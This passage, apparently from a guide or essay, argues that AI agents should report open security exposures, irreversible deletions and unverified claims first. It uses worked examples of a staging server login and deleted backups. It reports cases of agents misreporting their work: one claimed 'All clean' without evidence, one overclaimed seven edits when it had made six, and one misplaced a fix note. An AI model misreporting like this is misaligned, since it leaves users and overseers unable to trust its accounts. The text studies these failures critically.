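Yang and colleagues similarly propose that an agent claiming its work is complete should name the version it means, the conditions under which it checked, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent reported "All clean" after seeing one line of output from a code checker. The line showed only that the check had run and changed nothing. If the agent had quoted that line, the user could have seen that it did not prove the code was free of errors.

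Nobody has tested whether entries like these lead people to close exposures sooner. The argument for including them is that a reader who lacks one of these facts has to find it, and may not bother.

### Reports for the login and the backups

Suppose the developer has agreed to leave the staging server open until 17:00 in order to test it. A poor report would be:

> Done! The login on the staging server is off and everything is working. You can start testing.

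Every claim in it is true. But a developer who reads it the next morning would not learn from it that the server was public, or when the login was due to come back on. A better report would be:

> The staging server has had no login since 14:05, and anyone on the internet can read or change the customer records on it. A timer is set to restore the login at 17:00, but it has not run yet. Could you check then that the server requires a password? Running `login on` will restore the login sooner. The change also removed the login from the administrators' pages, so I blocked outside access to them at 14:09. I have not checked whether the server stores passwords for other systems.

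The developer knew most of this when they agreed to the change. The agent can repeat it without reopening the decision, because it is describing the server's current state to someone who may have forgotten it, or to a colleague who never knew. Only the side effect on the administrators' pages is new to the developer. Strangers could have reached those pages for four minutes, and the developer may want to check the logs for that period.

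The timer should run on the server rather than inside the agent's session, which may end before 17:00. Once it has run, the agent or the harness should add a closing note:

> The login came back on at 17:00, and a test from an outside address confirmed it. The server was open for 2 hours 55 minutes. The access log shows two visits from addresses I do not recognise.

Without the last sentence, the developer might think the matter was over, although those visitors may have copied customer records.

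For the backups, suppose the user chose to keep the one copy from 2025 that was known to restore, and told the agent to delete the other 13. A poor report would be:

> I deleted 13 old backups and freed 195 GB. Disk usage is back to normal.

The user would conclude that the problem was solved. A better report would be:

> Only one backup of the database is known to restore, and it dates from December 2025. If the disk fails now, you could lose everything entered since then. Last night's backup failed a test restore. I don't know why, and I haven't tested this year's other backups. The database administrator should repair the backup job before it runs again at 02:00 and then test the new copy. At 11:20 I deleted the other 13 backups from 2025, as you asked, which freed 195 GB. I found no way to recover them, but the storage provider may have copies.

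The agent's report begins with the broken backup, although the agent did not cause it, because somebody can still remove that danger. Leaving the backup out would be silent safe completion. The deletion comes near the end because the user chose it and can do little about it now.

### Order and length

A report should list open exposures first, starting with the one that could do the most harm soonest. It should then list changes that nobody can undo and exposures that the agent has already closed. The ordinary account of the work can follow. A user who wants to know whether the tests passed will keep reading until they find out, but may then stop and miss an open login that is reported after the test results.

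The evidence for this order is indirect. Many Chrome users continued past a security warning within 1.5 seconds, which suggests that people read at most the start of a message. But users may read a work report more carefully, because they have been waiting for it.

An agent can decide what to include by asking whether a change still affects who can get in, what could be lost, or what the next person will assume about the system. By that test, it would report a disabled login but leave out a temporary file it created and removed, or a general reminder to review all code before release. If every report ends with ten such reminders, users will learn to skip the end, just as alert fatigue leads them to ignore prompts.

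Too much caution can also hide what the agent achieved. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a help text in seven places when it had finished only six. A good correction would keep the six and point out the seventh. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the error, but the user would no longer know which parts they could rely on. Yang and colleagues suggest that tests of reporting should include an over-hedged report alongside a false one and a faithful one, so that agents do not get credit for vagueness.

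When a task leaves no exposure behind, one line is enough, such as "Login, firewall and backup settings are the same as before the task." The agent should write this only if it has compared the settings, because otherwise the claim is unsupported, and a user is more likely to rely on it than on most other claims.

### A record for the next person

A report in a chat window reaches only the person who started the task. A colleague who takes over the staging server next week won't see it, and neither will an agent that starts a new session. Yang and colleagues point out that agents resuming long tasks rely on records left by earlier sessions. A false claim that the first reader misses may therefore never be checked again.

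The agent should also record each open exposure where people will look for it. If the change is part of a code update, the agent should record it in the pull request, where colleagues review the update before adding it to the project. Otherwise, a ticket in the team's task system is better, because it can have an owner and a due date. The ticket for the staging server would belong to the developer and be due at 17:00. The developer should close it only after checking that the server requires a password, because the timer may have failed.

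The agent also has to put the entry in the right record. In one session from the work-report study, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR" (pull request), but the team had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix. A note about an open login could be lost the same way if the agent adds it to a pull request that nobody will open again.

A mistake saved in a lasting record needs to be corrected there as well as in the chat. An agent in the same study miscounted a list of unfinished tasks and saved the wrong number in a project file. When the user questioned the number, the agent had to correct the file and deliver the change before the problem was solved. Similarly, a note that the login is off needs to be updated once the login is back on, or the next agent may try to fix something that already works.

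A public record can create a new risk, because anyone who reads a public ticket saying that a server has no login learns where to attack. In one task from the Singapore and Korea evaluation, agents had to turn security findings into issues and a summary report without exposing details such as passwords and internal addresses. They met almost all the criteria for doing the task correctly, but only 10% of runs met every criterion for handling the data safely. The agent should put the full entry in a private ticket. If it also needs to leave a public note, the note should contain only a link to that ticket until somebody has closed the exposure.
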